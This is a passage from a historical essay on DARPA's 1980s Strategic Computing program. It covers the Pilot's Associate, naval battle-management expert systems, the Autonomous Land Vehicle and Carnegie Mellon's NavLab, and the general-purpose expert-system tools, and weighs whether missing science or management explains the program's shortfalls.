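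DARPA had no similar program to build on, so it paid Perceptronics, a research company, and several others for preliminary studies, which divided the work among five cooperating expert systems. Banks and Lizza (1991), who managed the project for the Air Force, described the five systems in *Pilot's Associate*. One assessor tracked the world outside the aircraft, and another tracked the aircraft's own systems. A tactics planner responded to immediate dangers, a mission planner handled the wider plan, and an interface interacted with the pilot.

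Engineers at the Air Force's Wright Aeronautical Laboratory in Ohio did most of the detailed planning. One of them later recalled that the statement of work, the document telling contractors what to do, became "almost philosophical." It set no detailed performance requirements, so the contractors, unlike those in SUR, had no fixed list of numerical targets. The engineer thought the freedom to discover objectives along the way had justified the risk.

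In February 1986, DARPA chose two teams for the Pilot's Associate. Lockheed's team of eight companies and universities received $13.2 million to work on air-to-air combat, and McDonnell Aircraft's team of three companies received $8.8 million to work on attacks against ground targets. Both firms agreed to pay half the cost of the work because they hoped it would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter. Their willingness to pay is evidence that they took the technology seriously, though the fighter contract was worth far more to them than the Pilot's Associate.

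Lockheed gave its first major demonstration in March 1988, in a simulated cockpit. According to the Good Science Project, the system identified and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. But it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight, which made it six times too slow to use in real time.

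Nobody at the time regarded the project as late. Much of the software wasn't running on the fastest machines available, and the planners reasonably expected to move it to parallel computers around 1990. If computing power for a given price doubled every 12 to 18 months, as Huang and colleagues estimated, a sixfold gain would take two and a half to four years. A computer at the same price could then have run Lockheed's 1988 software in real time by sometime between late 1990 and early 1992. Engineers would still have had to make it small and rugged enough for a fighter.

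The Air Force was pleased with the demonstration and hoped to have a system ready for aircraft within three years. The developers rewrote programs in faster languages and moved some of the expert systems to faster computers. In a second demonstration, in November 1989, the system also reasoned from imperfect sensor data. The project then entered a stage meant to prepare the system for the time pressure and uncertainty of battle.

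The expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice because each pursued its own objective. Lockheed's team responded with a "plan and goal graph," which laid out the goals a pilot might have and the ways of achieving them. The system used the graph to infer the pilot's intentions and keep its advice consistent with them.

The software also could not reliably recognize certain maneuvers or predict where they would leave the aircraft in relation to one another, which a tactical adviser needs to know. By about 1991, it was clear that the project would not produce a working cockpit system. Banks and Lizza, quoted by the Good Science Project, wrote that the program "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design," citing methods for reasoning under uncertainty, models of pilots' behavior and software development tools. Engineers lacked good ways to check that a system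 meant to advise people in combat would behave correctly.

Banks and Lizza did not consider this a simple failure, because the application was meant partly to advance research by exposing what was missing. The Good Science Project also thinks the project largely served its purpose. That is a fair judgment of what researchers learned. But by this standard an application succeeds whether it works or shows why it can't, and DARPA had promoted the program to Congress by promising working applications.

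Miller's *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes a later Army program that continued the idea, aiming to develop an associate for flight demonstration in an attack and scout helicopter. The associate's interface also tried to estimate what the crew intended and used that estimate to manage the information on their displays.

### Naval Battle Management

For the Navy, the planners imagined a system that would display everything known about a battle, guess what the enemy intended and explain its reasoning. It would propose courses of action, simulate their likely results and write the operations plan once the commander had chosen one. The planners estimated that the system would require 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second.

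DARPA split the work into one system for a ship and another for Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The shipboard system, called the Combat Action Team, built on work that Carnegie Mellon had been doing for the Navy since the 1970s. It watched for threats to a carrier group and recommended responses. The Navy put a version aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986 and judged it useful after exercises in May. An improved version went with the ship on a six-month tour of the western Pacific, although it still could not keep up with events in real time.

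Secrecy made development awkward because many of Carnegie Mellon's researchers had no security clearance, and some didn't want one, so they could not see the data their system would use. They tested it on invented data and sent a new version to the Navy twice a year. Navy staff added the real data, then removed it before returning the system for more work. The Navy also sent people to Pittsburgh for long stays, which helped the researchers guess better.

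The Pearl Harbor system, like the Pilot's Associate, was to have five expert systems. The first, FRESH, monitored the readiness of ships and helped staff decide which to assign to a task. The others were to compare American and enemy strength, simulate campaigns, write operations plans and help develop strategy for a whole region.

The Navy installed the computers in 1985, and a test bed in a room near the fleet's operations center was ready in March 1986. The test bed received the same data as the headquarters but could not affect real operations. Experienced officers tried each prototype under working conditions and told the developers what to change. FRESH arrived in June and passed its demonstration in August. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes a job that had taken the staff 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely to monitor its ships in the Pacific.

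FRESH is the clearest success among the 1983 applications, but it covers the least ambitious part of the plan. It dealt mainly with the Navy's own ships, whose condition the Navy could learn by asking. The systems for simulating campaigns and planning operations were closer in purpose to what DARPA had promised, but they were much further behind schedule. Roland and Shiman report that work on the second expert system began in August 1987, nearly a year late, probably because of budget problems. Work on the other three did not start until 1988.

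The Good Science Project attributes the Navy's success largely to the close relationship between developers and users. Live data and daily contact with officers exposed faults early, and the finished product was already at headquarters, so installing it was not a separate struggle. The Navy had also committed its support, including some money, at the start.

Support alone can't explain the difference, though. The Air Force was enthusiastic about the Pilot's Associate from the beginning, supervised it closely and brought in experienced flight crews to advise the developers.

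The Navy's problem was easier in other ways. A staff used to waiting 15 hours was glad to wait 90 minutes, whereas a pilot might have only seconds. An officer also had time to notice if FRESH recommended the wrong ship. The computers could take up part of a quiet room instead of having to fit in a cockpit. FRESH was useful before anyone had built the other four expert systems, while a pilot needed all five parts of the associate to work together.

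## How dated demonstrations shaped the Autonomous Land Vehicle

The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) was SC's showcase, and DARPA invited reporters to watch it drive. Unlike the Pilot's Associate, it had dated numerical targets from the beginning. It passed its formal demonstrations from 1985 to 1987, but researchers who were supposed to benefit from the project came to think the demonstrations were hindering their work.

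In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle and test it near Denver. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. Martin Marietta built an eight-ton fiberglass box on eight wheels, 14 feet long and 10 feet high, with a diesel engine, racks of computers and a camera on top.

Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who planned the applications, deliberately set ambitious milestones. According to *Putting SC to Work*, a chapter of Roland and Shiman's history, he hoped that pressure to deliver would advance the research. He and Ohlander asked vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. Kelly found the answers so cautious that he "sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly thought too easy and the researchers thought too hard.

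### The schedule and the results

The schedule changed as the project went on. In 1983 DARPA planned for the vehicle to reach 80 km/h on roads by 1990, according to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (1985), by Leighty and Lane of the Army, gave 50 km/h for 1990 and listed one main demonstration a year. *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (1985), by Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues at Martin Marietta, listed demonstrations only to 1987. Where the table gives two distances, the first is the Army's and the second is Martin Marietta's.

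| Date | Planned | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km of smooth road at 5 km/h, at least 75% of it by vision | 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds (about 3.5 km/h), 86% by vision |
| November 1985 | 2 or 5 km of road at up to 10 km/h | Passed a course with a sharp curve and a turnaround, though it often behaved erratically |
| 1986 | 5 or 20 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles | June: 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h. October: avoided obstacles, and reached 20 km/h on a stretch without any |
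| 1987 | 5 or 10 km cross-country at up to 5 km/h | From August: cross-country trials of several km at 3.5 to 5 km/h. November: road demonstration at up to 20 km/h, or 8 km/h around obstacles |
| 1988 | 20 km through a road network at up to 20 km/h, using landmarks | Not held |
| 1989 | 20 km of desert with obstacles at up to 10 km/h | Not held |
| 1990 | 20 km through woods, and 50 km on roads at up to 50 km/h | Not held |

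The formal demonstrations, which Roland and Shiman count as successes, are less impressive when compared with the 1985 schedules. The vehicle averaged less than 5 km/h in the first demonstration. The formal demonstration of November 1987 took place on a road with plastic trash cans as obstacles, which is roughly what had been scheduled for 1986.

The vehicle drove cross-country in August 1987, when a team from Hughes came to Denver to test the planning software it had written for the project. The vehicle chose its own route from a digital map and steered around gullies, bushes and rocks, which no robot had done before. Over roughly a year of such trials, it completed about 75 percent of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h, two to three times the vehicle's speed.

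### How the vehicle found the road

*Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987) described the method that Martin Marietta used in its demonstrations through 1986.

1. The camera took a color picture, and a computer recorded the amount of red, green and blue at each point.
2. The computer subtracted blue from red and halved the result. The pavement was bluish and the dirt beside it reddish, so dirt got a higher score.
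3. The computer sampled points where the road should be, judging from the last picture and the vehicle's movement since then. It used their scores to set a cutoff and labeled everything below the cutoff as road.
4. Starting near the bottom of the picture, the computer searched upward for the border between road and non-road, then traced the border in both directions. It kept up to ten points on each side.
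5. The computer converted these points into positions on the ground. A second program used them to plot a smooth path, and a third steered.

The vision program took just over two seconds to process each picture. At top speed the vehicle could travel 18 meters between pictures.

The invented numbers below show what could go wrong with a cutoff of 20.

| Surface | Red | Blue | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
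| Road in sun | 110 | 100 | 5 | Road |
| Dirt beside the road, in sun | 160 | 80 | 40 | Not road |
| Dirt beside the road, in shadow | 32 | 16 | 8 | Road (wrong) |
| Dirt tracked onto the road | 160 | 80 | 40 | Not road (wrong) |

Shadow makes every color darker, which shrinks the difference between red and blue. Shaded dirt therefore gets a score close to that of pavement, and the traced border wanders off the road. Dirt on the pavement causes the opposite mistake, which came up often because heavy vehicles working around the ALV kept tracking dirt onto the test road.

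Shadows, potholes and patches of fresh tarmac also distorted the cutoff when they fell among the sampled points. The engineers reduced this problem by using only the 15 highest scores in the sample, since clean road usually scored higher than shadows or patches. That didn't help with dirt, which scored higher than clean road. In the fall, the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface, and the camera no longer recorded the pavement's own colors. The system's performance could change from one day to the next.

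Turk and colleagues tried two remedies for shadows. The first compared the proportions of the colors and ignored their brightness. This would work for the shaded dirt in the table, which has twice as much red as blue in sun or shadow, but it works less well if the light in the shadow differs in color from sunlight. The second treated sunlit road and shaded road as two separate groups of colors. By 1987 the engineers had tested this second method but had not yet used it to drive the vehicle. They still found the simple subtraction the most dependable.

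### The flat-earth assumption and the panning camera

A point in a single picture could be at any distance along the camera's line of sight. To settle the distance, Martin Marietta's engineers assumed that the road ahead lay in the same flat plane as the ground under the wheels. The calculation was then simple:

distance = camera height / tangent of the angle below horizontal

Suppose the camera is 3 meters up and a point on the road's edge appears 10 degrees below horizontal. The formula gives a distance of 17 meters. But the vehicle's body rocked on its undercarriage, especially on slopes. If the body has tipped the camera up by 2 degrees and the program hasn't corrected for it, the true angle is 8 degrees and the point is 21 meters away. The error is smaller for points close to the vehicle, so the parallel edges of a road would appear to converge. A road 6 meters wide would seem about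 5.4 meters wide at a distance of 10 meters and 4.8 meters wide at 21 meters. Hills and dips in the road caused similar errors.

The engineers knew about these faults. They had adopted the flat-earth method because Maryland's first program, which had worked in the laboratory, failed outdoors and sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. A later "hill-and-dale" program assumed the road had a constant width and raised or lowered its estimate of the surface to fit. It did better on slopes but failed on curves, and a small mistake in finding the edges could make it detect a hill that wasn't there. Maryland's fourth program could handle curves, but it ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, and Martin Marietta postponed it to the project's second phase.

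In early 1986, the engineers mounted the camera on a device that could turn it to follow a bend, and the vehicle veered from side to side until it ran off the road. They soon fixed the software, but the 40-pound camera stripped the device's gears whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly. Roland and Shiman write that the team had to scrap the device. Turk and colleagues still described a movable camera in 1987, so the team may have replaced the device. On fairly straight roads, the team preferred to keep the camera still and have the software shift the area it sampled, because even a small turn of the camera took time.

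The flat-earth program was a shortcut that suited the next demonstration, and an observer from the BDM Corporation worried that Martin Marietta was cutting corners by using it. But it was fast, and Turk and colleagues found it adequate for the roads and speeds of 1986. The camera failed because of a mechanical fault that had little to do with the choice of method. The fault showed up only because somebody had assembled the vehicle and driven it.

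### The case against the demonstrations

Part of the problem was the order in which DARPA signed its contracts. The vehicle was supposed to use results from a separate program of vision research, but MIT did not receive its contract for that work until August 1985, and three other contractors signed in 1986. DARPA had also added the May 1985 demonstration, six months before the first one it had planned, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Martin Marietta had to build the vehicle mostly from parts it could buy. It chose an image computer because the machine was available at once and a Maryland researcher knew how to use it, though Roland and Shiman call it "not a particularly good machine."

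The engineers then spent much of their time preparing for demonstrations. After the first one, they concluded that "too much time was wasted doing things not appropriate to proof of concept." In December 1985 DARPA added another yearly event, a preview of the technology for the next full demonstration. The engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration.

Some of the resulting software worked only in limited conditions. The subcontractor Advanced Decision Systems wrote an obstacle-avoidance program that worked only on roads, so the company could not test it even in a parking lot. Another program, which the vehicle used with its laser scanner, assumed a ground level and treated any cluster of readings far enough above it as an obstacle. The National Research Council reports that this worked on fairly flat roads but not in open country, where the assumed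 ground level was more likely to be wrong. The vehicle could not reliably detect obstacles less than 2 to 3 feet high, so the organizers of the cross-country trials chose routes without them.

The dated demonstrations may have done their most serious harm to other researchers. In 1983 DARPA had said that each application should be an experimental test bed, and that access to it would be important. But Martin Marietta had little time to set up experiments that might contribute nothing to the next demonstration. Its computers didn't run Unix, the operating system most academics used, and it had no ARPANET connection until at least late 1987. The speed targets also discouraged work that was best done slowly, such as finding better ways to divide an image into regions.

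Roland and Shiman conclude that the original ALV "stifled" technology instead of advancing it. Their evidence is good on how the engineers spent their time and on who could use the vehicle. It is weaker on the vision failures, because Carnegie Mellon's researchers, who had worked under much looser milestones, still found in 1991 that no single vision system could handle every kind of road.

### The case for the demonstrations

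Ohlander doubted the schedule but accepted that testing ideas on a real vehicle would expose their faults and speed up progress in the field. Maryland's first program supports this view, since its faults had not appeared in the laboratory. Turk and colleagues wrote that analyzing a failed test was often "much more informative than a success."

The demonstrations also forced engineers to make separate pieces of software work together. By November 1985, the vehicle was running 25,000 to 30,000 lines of code on ten processors, and its builders blamed this complexity for its erratic behavior. They later split the program that planned its movements into separately replaceable parts. By 1987, they had installed new computers that could run other laboratories' software more easily, and Carnegie Mellon had supplied programs for planning routes, detecting obstacles and analyzing terrain. The Hughes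 team made its cross-country run in August 1987, and the National Research Council attributes the run's speed to the close link Hughes had made between planning and vision.

Speed records are a less convincing defense. DARPA claimed that in May 1985 the ALV drove 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle, and the National Research Council puts the gain at about 1,000 times. But the council also mentions a Japanese vehicle that used specialized hardware to follow white lines on roads at up to 30 km/h in 1977. The ALV's achievement was driving on roads without such lines, and later driving off-road.

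The Good Science Project reports that DARPA's budget for vision research rose from $2–3 million a year to $8–9 million when SC began. The promise of a robot vehicle probably helped, but the increase came before any demonstration. Kelly sought publicity to keep Congress and the armed services interested. It did not win over the Army, and it is hard to tell whether it protected the budget afterward.

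The Good Science Project nevertheless calls the vehicle an "extreme pull" on DARPA's vision research and thinks it should not be judged only as a failed application. The early demonstrations fit that description best, because they revealed problems that nobody had anticipated. But each new demonstration also took time that the engineers could have spent solving those problems.

### Carnegie Mellon's NavLab

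Ohlander had expected the demonstrations to leave little time for experiments, and he wanted to see "what a university could do with a lot less money." In 1984 he hired Carnegie Mellon to work on road following with its own robots. One of them, the six-wheeled Terregator, was about the size of a desk. At first it was no better than Martin Marietta's vehicle. Its black-and-white cameras had trouble seeing the edges of gray paths in a park near the campus, and the software sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads. The researchers had to mark the paths with masking tape.

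In May 1985 the university proposed a larger vehicle, the NavLab (short for "navigation laboratory"), based on a Chevrolet van. Chuck Thorpe, who led the road-following work with the vision researcher Takeo Kanade, liked to say that it had "onboard power, onboard computers, onboard sensors, and onboard graduate students." The students could watch a program fail, fix it and try again on the spot.

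The van drove under its own vision system for the first time in October 1986. The next month the team showed DARPA a system that followed a narrow, winding path through the park. Thorpe and Kanade wrote in *1986 Year End Report for Road Following at Carnegie Mellon* (1987) that the system coped with shadows, puddles, dirt and leaves, and that it stopped if something blocked the whole path. These were some of the conditions that gave the ALV the most trouble. But the NavLab moved at only 10 centimeters a second (0.36 km/h) in its early tests, while the ALV had reached 20 km/h on a clear road that October.

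*Vision and navigation for the Carnegie-Mellon Navlab* (Thorpe, Hebert and colleagues, 1988) reported that the van could drive continuously on roads while avoiding obstacles. That year Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student, published a paper on ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer from examples of a person driving, so programmers no longer had to specify which features of a road mattered. The National Research Council credits ALVINN with raising road speeds from 20 km/h to more than 80 km/h by 1991, one year after DARPA's original date for that speed. But ALVINN only followed roads, while the demonstration planned for 1990 also included route planning and a drive through woods. *Toward Autonomous Driving* (Thorpe, Hebert and colleagues, 1991) still described perception as an obstacle to building autonomous vehicles.

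The comparison favors looser milestones, but it has several weaknesses:

- **Timing.** The NavLab team kept working for years after DARPA had cancelled the ALV. ALVINN also depended on a new way to train neural networks, which SC had not set out to develop. A freer schedule made it easier to try the method but did not produce it.
- **Different jobs.** Martin Marietta had to drive fast in public and use other organizations' software. DARPA also asked Carnegie Mellon to combine other laboratories' work, and the university largely gave up, because software it wrote itself worked better.
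- **Cost.** Carnegie Mellon offered to build its first two vans for less than $1.2 million, while the ALV's first phase cost more than $13 million. The smaller figure covers the vehicles but not the research, and budget cuts reduced the order to one van.
- **Shelter.** The ALV drew the attention of Congress and the press, so the NavLab could fail without embarrassing DARPA. The university might have had less freedom if its van had been the showcase.

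Carnegie Mellon was also unusually good at building complete robots, as it had been at building complete speech systems. It still had deadlines, since DARPA required all its vision contractors to produce working software within two years. The NavLab is good evidence that a skilled team can make progress without frequent public tests, but it can't show that Martin Marietta would have done as well with the same freedom.

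### Why DARPA cancelled the vehicle

On 6 November 1987, the day after the successful road demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review the project. Kanade praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven." He said the company spent much of its time "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for a demonstration, instead of combining the results of DARPA's research. Kanade was not a neutral judge, since he was a leader of the NavLab work, but the other researchers probably agreed with him.

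DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and stopped developing the vehicle on the panel's advice. From March 1988, Martin Marietta was to maintain it as a test bed for vision researchers, the role that demonstrations had displaced. Few researchers came, and many preferred to collect pictures from its sensors and take them back to their own laboratories. The test bed would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year, plus $2 million for related projects, and DARPA found the expense hard to justify for so few users.

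The vehicle had no military customer either. In 1985 Leighty and Lane wrote that Army users wanted autonomous vehicles and that the laboratories considered the technology immature. But the Army had not helped plan or pay for the ALV, and by 1988 it still had no formal requirement for robotic combat vehicles. One officer complained that the ALV was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency, and Martin Marietta stopped work that winter.

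## Missing science or poor management

The land vehicle had weak vision software and a schedule that hindered the researchers, so it is hard to say which did more to end it. Expert systems are a clearer case because the companies that DARPA hired to improve them had no public road tests to prepare for, and their program managers mostly left them alone for the first three years. The companies still did not deliver the tool that the rest of SC depended on.

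### The general-purpose expert system

An expert system has two main parts: a knowledge base of facts and if-then rules, which programmers usually collect by interviewing specialists, and an inference engine, which applies them to a particular case. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford and his colleagues announced the first well-known expert system, DENDRAL, in 1968. It worked out which molecule could have produced a given set of laboratory measurements. Feigenbaum concluded that how well such programs worked depended above all on the amount and quality of their expert knowledge.

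That meant they took a lot of work to build. MYCIN, a medical diagnosis program that Feigenbaum helped develop, took 20 person-years and had 475 rules, or about 24 per person-year. Researchers then removed the medical knowledge and kept the rest as a "shell" called EMYCIN, which other people could fill with rules on another subject.

DARPA wanted a far more capable shell that a programmer could take off the shelf, load with knowledge of flying, naval tactics or terrain, and use. Roland and Shiman call this goal the "generic expert system." Saul Amarel, who ran DARPA's computing office before Schwartz, thought the phrase was a contradiction in terms, because expertise is always in a particular subject.

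The plan called for a system with 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second, which was 15 times the size and at least 120 times the speed of existing systems. An existing system took 20 to 40 seconds to go through all its rules once, while the planned one would take 2.5 seconds.

The planners may have wanted even more speed. DARPA's 1983 plan mentions rates of "up to 5 times real time," which Roland and Shiman take to mean that the computer could run five times slower than events. But the planners had just discussed simulations that run faster than real time. If they meant five times faster, the target was 60,000 rules a second, or 600 to 1,200 times the existing speed.

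### Why faster computers did not help

Strategic Computing got much of the speed it sought. Applying a single rule could take tens of thousands of instructions. At 50,000 instructions per rule, applying 12,000 rules a second would require 600 million instructions a second, and by 1988 the Connection Machine 2 could sustain 2 billion to 10 billion operations a second. The comparison is rough, because that machine was fast only when thousands of processors could work at once, and one step in a chain of reasoning often has to wait for another. Even so, DARPA by then had very fast computers but no general-purpose expert system to run on them.

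The planners had identified the slowest step in building an expert system, which was getting specialists to explain what they knew and putting it into a form that a computer could use. Faster computers would not shorten the interviews with specialists. Builders did get faster, however, and in 1986 a system called GASOIL needed only one person-year for 2,500 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take 12 person-years, compared with about 1,260 at MYCIN's rate. Rules vary too much in difficulty for either figure to be a forecast, but the number of rules alone probably did not make DARPA's goal unreachable.

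Keeping the rules consistent was harder. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, warned around the time SC began that expert systems would not scale up. He recalled his reasons in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers. One was that a system can't scale up if the time needed to add a rule keeps growing with the number of rules already in it. If programmers had to check each rule against every other, a system with 2,000 rules would have about 2 million pairs to check, and one with 30,000 would have about 450 million. A computer can find some of the conflicts, but a person has to decide which rule is right or write another rule for when each applies.

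Some reasoning problems also grow too fast for hardware to keep up. If each added item doubles the number of combinations a program has to consider, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about 10 more items in the same time, because 10 doublings multiply the number of combinations by 1,024. The program needs a method for ignoring most of the combinations, which adding processors does not provide.

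Lenat also worried that each expert system was built from scratch, without the millions of everyday rules that people take for granted. A program that schedules ship repairs has no rule that a ship can't be in two ports at once unless somebody adds it. Feigenbaum later conceded that the first generation of expert systems was narrow, brittle and isolated.

### What IntelliCorp and Teknowledge built

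In February 1984 Ronald Ohlander, who ran DARPA's AI work, invited proposals for research on expert systems. He received fifty and recommended six. Five were for particular features, such as explaining a conclusion or reasoning from uncertain facts. The sixth, for general-purpose tools, came from Teknowledge, a young company near Stanford that Feigenbaum had helped start. Lynn Conway, who had rewritten the SC plan for Cooper, insisted on a second toolmaker, so Ohlander added IntelliCorp, a nearby company that Feigenbaum had also helped start.

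IntelliCorp began by selling biologists access to a program that helped them plan gene-cloning experiments. When sales disappointed, it developed a shell called KEE, which went on the market in late 1983. DARPA gave the company about $1.3 million to extend KEE. The new tool was supposed to gather and organize knowledge, keep track of several hypothetical situations, withdraw a conclusion when its basis changed, explain its results and make plans. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities, but nobody had tried to combine them in one program.

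Teknowledge received about $1.8 million for ABE, a framework meant to let different kinds of programs work together. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had worked on the Hearsay-II speech system at Carnegie Mellon, led the project. ABE would provide blackboards like Hearsay-II's, bring in existing software and pass data between programs written in different languages.

Allen Sears, a Navy pilot turned computer scientist, took over as program manager in 1984. He seldom visited either company. About twice a year he brought the leaders of all his projects together to report to one another, and he judged the projects largely by how those meetings went. Neither company had made a breakthrough by 1986, but he thought both had done enough to deserve renewal, and he asked for $5.4 million to fund Teknowledge for two more years.

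Then Schwartz took over the office. In an encyclopedia article published in 1987, he had argued that AI lacked unifying principles and that expert systems owed their success to clever programming for narrow tasks. If he was right, they were unlikely to lead to a general tool. Richard Fikes, who led IntelliCorp's project, remembered Schwartz sitting at one end of a hotel dining hall while each contractor stood alone at the other and justified his funding in fifteen minutes or less. Schwartz let the two contracts continue, but he told the companies that they would get no new money for their tools, that they might not get all they had been promised, and that they had to deliver whatever they could by the end of fiscal 1990.

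ABE was late and did less than planned. Developers used it to model the Pilot's Associate and to build a prototype that simulated naval campaigns, but Teknowledge couldn't sell it. IntelliCorp added several of the promised features to KEE. Fikes left in October 1987, and without him the researchers worked on their own parts of the problem and nobody combined their work. Both companies went back to building systems for one customer at a time. Denny Brown, who had worked at Teknowledge, said at the Computer History Museum's meeting that such systems were expensive and took a lot of human labor.

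Hayes-Roth lowered his expectations in stages. He concluded from ABE that, for the time being, developers would have to supply the intelligence needed to fit the parts together. In 1992 he wrote that the field still had no theory of how to organize knowledge so that a rule-based system could grow and still be understood. A year later he wrote that existing expert systems "had no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence," though he also thought that narrower ones had a secure place in industry. Hayes-Roth had run the project and so had a personal reason to blame the science, but he had also accepted responsibility for the project's failure, and his views of 1992 and 1993 are close to what Schwartz, who ended his funding, had written in 1987.

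Schwartz's deadline gave the companies about three years less than the 1983 plan had allowed. That can't explain why there was no breakthrough in the first three years, or why nobody finished the tool afterward with other funding.

DARPA did make one avoidable mistake when its second contract barred Teknowledge from spending program money to translate ABE from Lisp into C. Lisp was popular in AI laboratories, but General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, wanted its expert systems in C, which was more common. Advanced Decision Systems, which also worked for DARPA, benefited from a similar translation. In 1981 it built a document-search program around EMYCIN for the government. Its co-founder Brian McCune told the museum's meeting that no client wanted a product in Lisp. The company rewrote the program in C, which made it much faster, and in 1988 formed a new firm, Verity, to sell it.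 Verity went public in 1995. But its program did only one job, and a C version of ABE would still have lacked the general abilities that DARPA wanted.

### The case against DARPA's managers

The table lists the eight management schemes that Roland and Shiman counted. The first was more a habit than a scheme, and it applied whenever no other scheme was in place.

| Source | Idea | What became of it |
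|---|---|---|
| DARPA tradition | Back risky projects with large possible gains | Guided SC throughout, but gave no method for connecting projects |
| Kahn | Follow promising results from chips up to applications | He never wrote it down for others and left in 1985 |
| Cooper | Let dated applications dictate the research | It won the money from Congress; he left in 1985 |
| Conway | Combine Kahn's approach with Cooper's | She fell out with Kahn and left in 1985 |
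| Ohlander | Have one contractor combine the parts of each AI technology | He left before finishing it |
| Amarel | Reunite two DARPA offices and regroup the projects | Budget crises took up much of his time |
| Schwartz | Pay for whatever is advancing fastest | It took money from lagging parts that the applications needed |
| Squires | Start small and pay more as a design proves itself | It worked for parallel computers but abandoned machine intelligence |

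Kahn, Cooper and Conway left within months of one another, about two years after DARPA completed the plan. Turnover was just as fast at lower levels. Between 1984 and 1987, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge dealt with three program managers (Ohlander, Sears and Robert Simpson) under three office directors (Kahn, Amarel and Schwartz). Some of this was normal at DARPA, whose admirers count short terms among its strengths. But short terms suit a project that can finish in three years better than a ten-year plan whose parts must be combined at the end.

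Stephen Squires's tenure is the strongest evidence for critics of the turnover among managers. He stayed for ten years, and the parallel computers he managed were SC's most visible success. But the speech work also changed managers and still met most of its targets.

The budget cuts of 1986 and 1987 are a weaker explanation. The 1985 Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act required automatic cuts to reduce the federal deficit. President Reagan protected his missile defense program, so the cuts fell harder on programs such as SC, and Amarel spent much of his two years at DARPA trying to get the money back. But DARPA renewed both expert-system contracts during the cuts. The computer work had also recovered from an earlier cut. In September 1984 DARPA had budgeted $20 million for new computer designs in fiscal 1985, but by the following March that budget had fallen to about $8 million.

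AI research may even have had too much money at the start of Strategic Computing. DARPA's annual spending on AI research rose from $14 million to $44 million, and one observer thought Ohlander risked having more money than scientists. This is a criticism of the plan, since DARPA could expand the budget in a year but could not train researchers that quickly.

Critics also point to divided authority, since component managers did not answer to application managers. This surely caused delays. Some researchers waited for components that never came, and others finished components after DARPA had cancelled the application meant to use them. For expert systems, though, DARPA had partly solved the problem. IntelliCorp's contract required it to give its tool to other SC contractors and help them use it, and application builders did use both KEE and ABE. They still lacked the general-purpose system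 because no one had built it.

### Two managers, four fields

SC contains something close to a controlled comparison, because two program managers each took charge of two fields of AI in the mid-1980s.

| Program manager | Field that met most of its targets | Field that fell well short |
|---|---|---|
| Sears | Speech | Expert systems |
| Simpson | Natural language | Vision |

The quality of the manager does not explain the outcomes, since one man should then have had two successes and the other two failures. Turnover at the top and the budget crises do not explain them either, because they affected all four fields. Even the organization was similar in large-vocabulary speech and vision. Ohlander's scheme made Carnegie Mellon responsible for combining other laboratories' results in both, and it did much better in speech.

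This suggests that the state of the science mattered more than the management. But the fields also differed in ways that DARPA at least partly controlled.

One difference between the projects was the customer. Naval staff tried the language system on their own questions, and IBM and Dragon Systems wanted speech recognition for products. The Army showed little interest in the vehicle that was supposed to use the vision research. The main users of the expert-system tools within Strategic Computing were other contractors, who needed something that worked for their own projects and had little reason to wait for a general solution.

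Measurement was another problem. Speech researchers could compare a program's output with what the speaker had said, and from the late 1980s DARPA had them run their systems on the same recordings. Nobody had an equivalent test for a general-purpose expert system, and the number of rules in a system is a poor measure of their quality. DARPA might have got more from Teknowledge and IntelliCorp if it had made both companies build the same three small systems every year and published how long each took.

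But results were also easier to measure in speech because the problem was clearer. A spoken sentence has one correct transcript, while two good officers may disagree about the best plan for a battle. A manager can introduce a test only where people can agree on what a right answer looks like, and reaching that agreement is a kind of scientific progress.

The contractors' differing experience also complicates the comparison. By 1984 Carnegie Mellon had worked on speech for more than a decade, while Teknowledge's research division was new and had never developed software as complex as ABE. But inexperience can't fully explain the failures, since Carnegie Mellon had plenty of experience in vision and the vision work still fell short.

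A better dividing line is how general the result had to be. Expert systems did useful work when developers built them for one job, such as tracking the readiness of the Pacific Fleet's ships. Even the successful language program fell short of general-purpose software. The same agency got good results from narrow versions of these technologies and poor results from general ones. DARPA's managers deserve the blame for promising the general versions by a set date despite warnings such as Lenat's, but different managers probably could not have built them either.

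### Japan, Britain and an American consortium

Japan's Fifth Generation project had similar ambitions but was managed differently. Ishikawa (1993) reports in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* that it ran from 1982 to 1992, cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million), and had a staff of around 100 young engineers. They set out to build computers with many processors that worked by logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer deduces the answer. The project's promoters also hoped for software that would work out what a user wanted and do it.

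The Japanese project was much better planned than SC. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* describes how the organizers brought together Japan's leading experts, collected information from the best people abroad, built a consensus about the future and distributed the resulting plan to industry. He considered this planning the most valuable part of the project.

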